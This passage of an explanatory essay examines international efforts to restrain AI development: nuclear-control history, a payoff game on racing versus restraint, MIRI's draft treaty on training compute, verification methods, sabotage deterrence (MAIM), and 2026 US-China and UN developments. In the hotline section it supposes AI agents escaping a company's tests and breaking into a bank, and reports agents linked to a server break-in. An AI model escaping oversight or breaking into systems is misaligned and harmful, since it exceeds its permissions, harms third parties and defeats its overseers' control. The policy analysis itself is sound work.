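The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then work out controls. The Soviet Union didn't want to lose its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually win a vote, or to let foreign inspectors into a closed country. Stalin also had his own bomb programme. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

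Much of the disagreement was about who would take a risk first. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own.

### What the superpowers accepted in 1987

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors were allowed to watch the gates of former missile factories for up to thirteen years. They could weigh any vehicle big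 enough to carry a banned missile, and sometimes x-ray it, but could not go inside the factory.

Mikhail Gorbachev was more willing than earlier Soviet leaders to let inspectors in, but the treaty also required much less than Baruch had proposed. Each country gave up one class of missile and kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so hiding a few missiles would have gained it little. The United States still withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, and in 2025 Russia announced it would no longer observe the limits either.

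An agreement to restrain AI would be closer to the problem states faced in 1946, when they tried to agree on international control of atomic energy. A state that cheated successfully might gain a decisive advantage, and inspectors would have to recognise a forbidden calculation, which has no size or weight.

### A game of restraint

A simple game shows when two rival states could keep an agreement to restrain AI development. If both restrain it, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 3. If either state races, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −40 instead.

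A state that races alone therefore gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −40 with probability *p*, which averages

10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*.

The other averages follow in the same way.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 6 | −40*p* |
| State races | 10 − 50*p* | 3 − 43*p* |

If the rival restrains, racing is better only when 10 − 50*p* is more than 6, which means *p* is below 8%. If the rival races, racing is better at any *p* below 100%, because the danger already exists and restraint only gives up the 3. So below 8%, a state does better to race whatever its rival does. Both then race and get less than the 6 each would get if both restrained, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

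Above 8%, neither state gains by breaking a joint restraint, but neither gains by being the first to leave a joint race either. Which of the two they end up in depends on what each expects of the other. Suppose a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *t*. Restraint gains it 50*p* − 4 if it is right about the rival and costs it 3 − 3*p* if it is wrong, so it should restrain when

*t*(50*p* − 4) > (1 − *t*)(3 − 3*p*).

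| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence in the rival needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 73% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 50% | 7% |

The more a government fears extinction from AI, the less it needs to trust its rival before agreeing to restrain AI. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at 10%. At that level, each government would still have to be fairly sure that the other would restrain AI too.

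Inspection can encourage restraint even between governments that don't fear a catastrophe. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state early enough for the other to start racing too, so the cheat gets the payoff for a joint race. If neither state expects a catastrophe, a chance of detection above 57% is enough to make cheating not worthwhile, since at 57% its expected payoff is 10 − 7 × 0.57, or about 6, the same as for restraint. If both put the risk of catastrophe at 5%, a detection chance of about 23% is enough.

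These payoffs are invented, and different ones would move the thresholds. Leaders would also act on the risk they believe exists, and two governments may disagree about it. In the game, two racers are no more dangerous than one, but in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, competition makes developers less careful. If the risk were 10% with one racer and more than about 16% with two, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

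### A treaty to stop training

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to keep anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it and press nearly every other country to join. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did.

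States would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. People could keep running existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

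The owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip, would have 120 days to place it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Working at a realistic speed, they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Reaching the monitored level would therefore take them

10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

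or about a week. Reaching the banned level would take a hundred times as long, about two years, which makes a single small cluster a poor way to break the main rule.

The treaty would also restrict research that could weaken these limits, as would the regime Barnett describes, which is based on this draft. Such research could weaken them through sudden jumps as well as steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The restrictions would cover the design of faster AI chips as well as training methods, but would allow most work on particular uses of AI, such as medicine.

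Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. Such monitoring would seriously intrude on people who had broken no law. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it necessary here.

If a state broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres, and they could do the same to a country that had never signed. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that these measures may fail, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building bombs despite sanctions.

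The draft also gives up Baruch's demand that there be no veto. A short-notice inspection of a suspected site would need the consent of every member of an executive council, initially just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. This makes the treaty easier for both to sign, but weakens it when a violation is suspected, which is when inspection matters most. If China refused, American officials would have to rely on spies and informers, then choose between tolerating a possible violation and attacking a nuclear power on suspicion.

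The draft's case for policing only training has also weakened since 2025. Scher and colleagues thought then that running that year's models would do little to bring superintelligence closer, but METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. Inspectors might now have to check what people use existing models for, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

### Six ways to check

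*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that a data centre's declared work is what its owner says it is, and they have to rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres. The paper proposes six methods that could each, if fully developed, provide separate evidence.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
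|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they have run | States may not trust the chip's maker, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices approved by both sides read the data passing between chips | Needs new equipment, which a state might tamper with |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the computing a site has done with the work it declared | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
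| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations and receive protection | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People can lie |
| Intelligence gathering | Each state spies on the other | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If a company declares work that should have taken its chips 8 million hours, but power meter readings imply 10 million, inspectors would ask about the extra 2 million. They would also rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both states trusted, to see whether it gave the declared results. A cheat might disguise secret training as inefficiency, so inspectors would need to know how much computing a given job ought to take. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

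The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a one in four chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were independent, together they would expose it 58% of the time. That would be just enough to deter cheating in the game above even if nobody feared a catastrophe. But the chances would not be independent, because a government that frightened its scientists into silence would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Exposure can also come too late. A defector revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme only after it had run for more than fifteen years.

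The technical methods would be less vulnerable to intimidation, but a determined state could probably evade them today. They also wouldn't enforce all of Scher and colleagues' treaty, since Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, still well above the treaty's limit of 16.

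Verification could make an agreement both more reliable and more attractive. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how foreign buyers used its chips, it could sell to some of them instead of banning exports to whole countries. The draft treaty lets members buy chips that outsiders can't. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Keeping the controls may be safer while nobody can verify how China uses the chips, but it removes one of the main rewards the United States could offer China for letting inspectors in.

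### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states that can't agree on a treaty might still restrain each other through fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres.

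The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival's project succeeded, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. In the game above, if successful sabotage left a lone racer with nothing, a state would have no reason to race once the chance of such sabotage exceeded 40%, even if it expected no catastrophe.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would usually only delay a project. A developer can restart a sabotaged training run from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. A state that expects to rule the world if it succeeds may accept many such delays. Rivals could deter such a state only by threatening things unrelated to AI, which would increase the risk of war.

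A threat also needs a red line, an act that will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest drawing it at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people. MIRI objects that this is dangerously late and that a company could approach the line by automating a little more of its research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. This objection has become more convincing in the year since, because AI does a growing share of the work at leading laboratories and nobody has agreed how much is too much.

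Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without specifying exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The power grid example applies less well to AI, because a laboratory could automate its research without outsiders knowing, whereas everyone would notice if the grid went down.

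States could overestimate or underestimate each other's progress on AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which China buys chips for a national cloud service and American officials wrongly conclude that it is preparing to build superintelligence. Officials might also miss a real advance, as senior officials did when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. OpenAI took months to understand what some of its own agents were doing, even with full access to its own records. A foreign intelligence service would have far less information, and spies who got good access could use it to steal the technology.

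Sabotage might also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became well protected against spies and hackers, only missiles could still threaten them. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that victims would struggle to tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the prospect of sabotage discourages a project regardless of who the saboteur is. That is true, but the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

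Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if no one had named the strategy. This is plausible, since states able to sabotage a threatening project will probably consider it anyway. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default, and that they can be stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it.

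The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests, since both rely on threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI wants a red line much earlier, when advanced chips are made or gathered into large clusters, and its draft treaty would ultimately rely on force. Violations of an earlier line would be easier to detect, but the state drawing it would have to threaten war over chips that might never do any harm.

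### The hotline, the Paris Call and the United Nations

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than a treaty on AI. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

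Neither the United States nor China promised any limits on AI at their summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, despite the countries' rivalry and American accusations that China steals AI technology.

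A hotline between governments could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company's tests and broke into a Chinese bank, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. American officials could tell them it wasn't, but only if the company had quickly noticed what its agents had done and reported it. In July, Hugging Face announced the break-in on its servers four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

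Other countries have tried to go further without the United States and China, the two that matter most. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

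On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is short for a treaty, since the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent talks even though both sides could count the missiles. A framework for reporting incidents or testing models might be possible in a year, but limits on training would need inspections that nobody has yet tried on a large scale.

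President Trump's position makes even the smaller version uncertain. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Earlier that month, he had said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). A limit that China also accepted and American inspectors could check might meet that condition, but it would be far more robust than anything he has said he would support.
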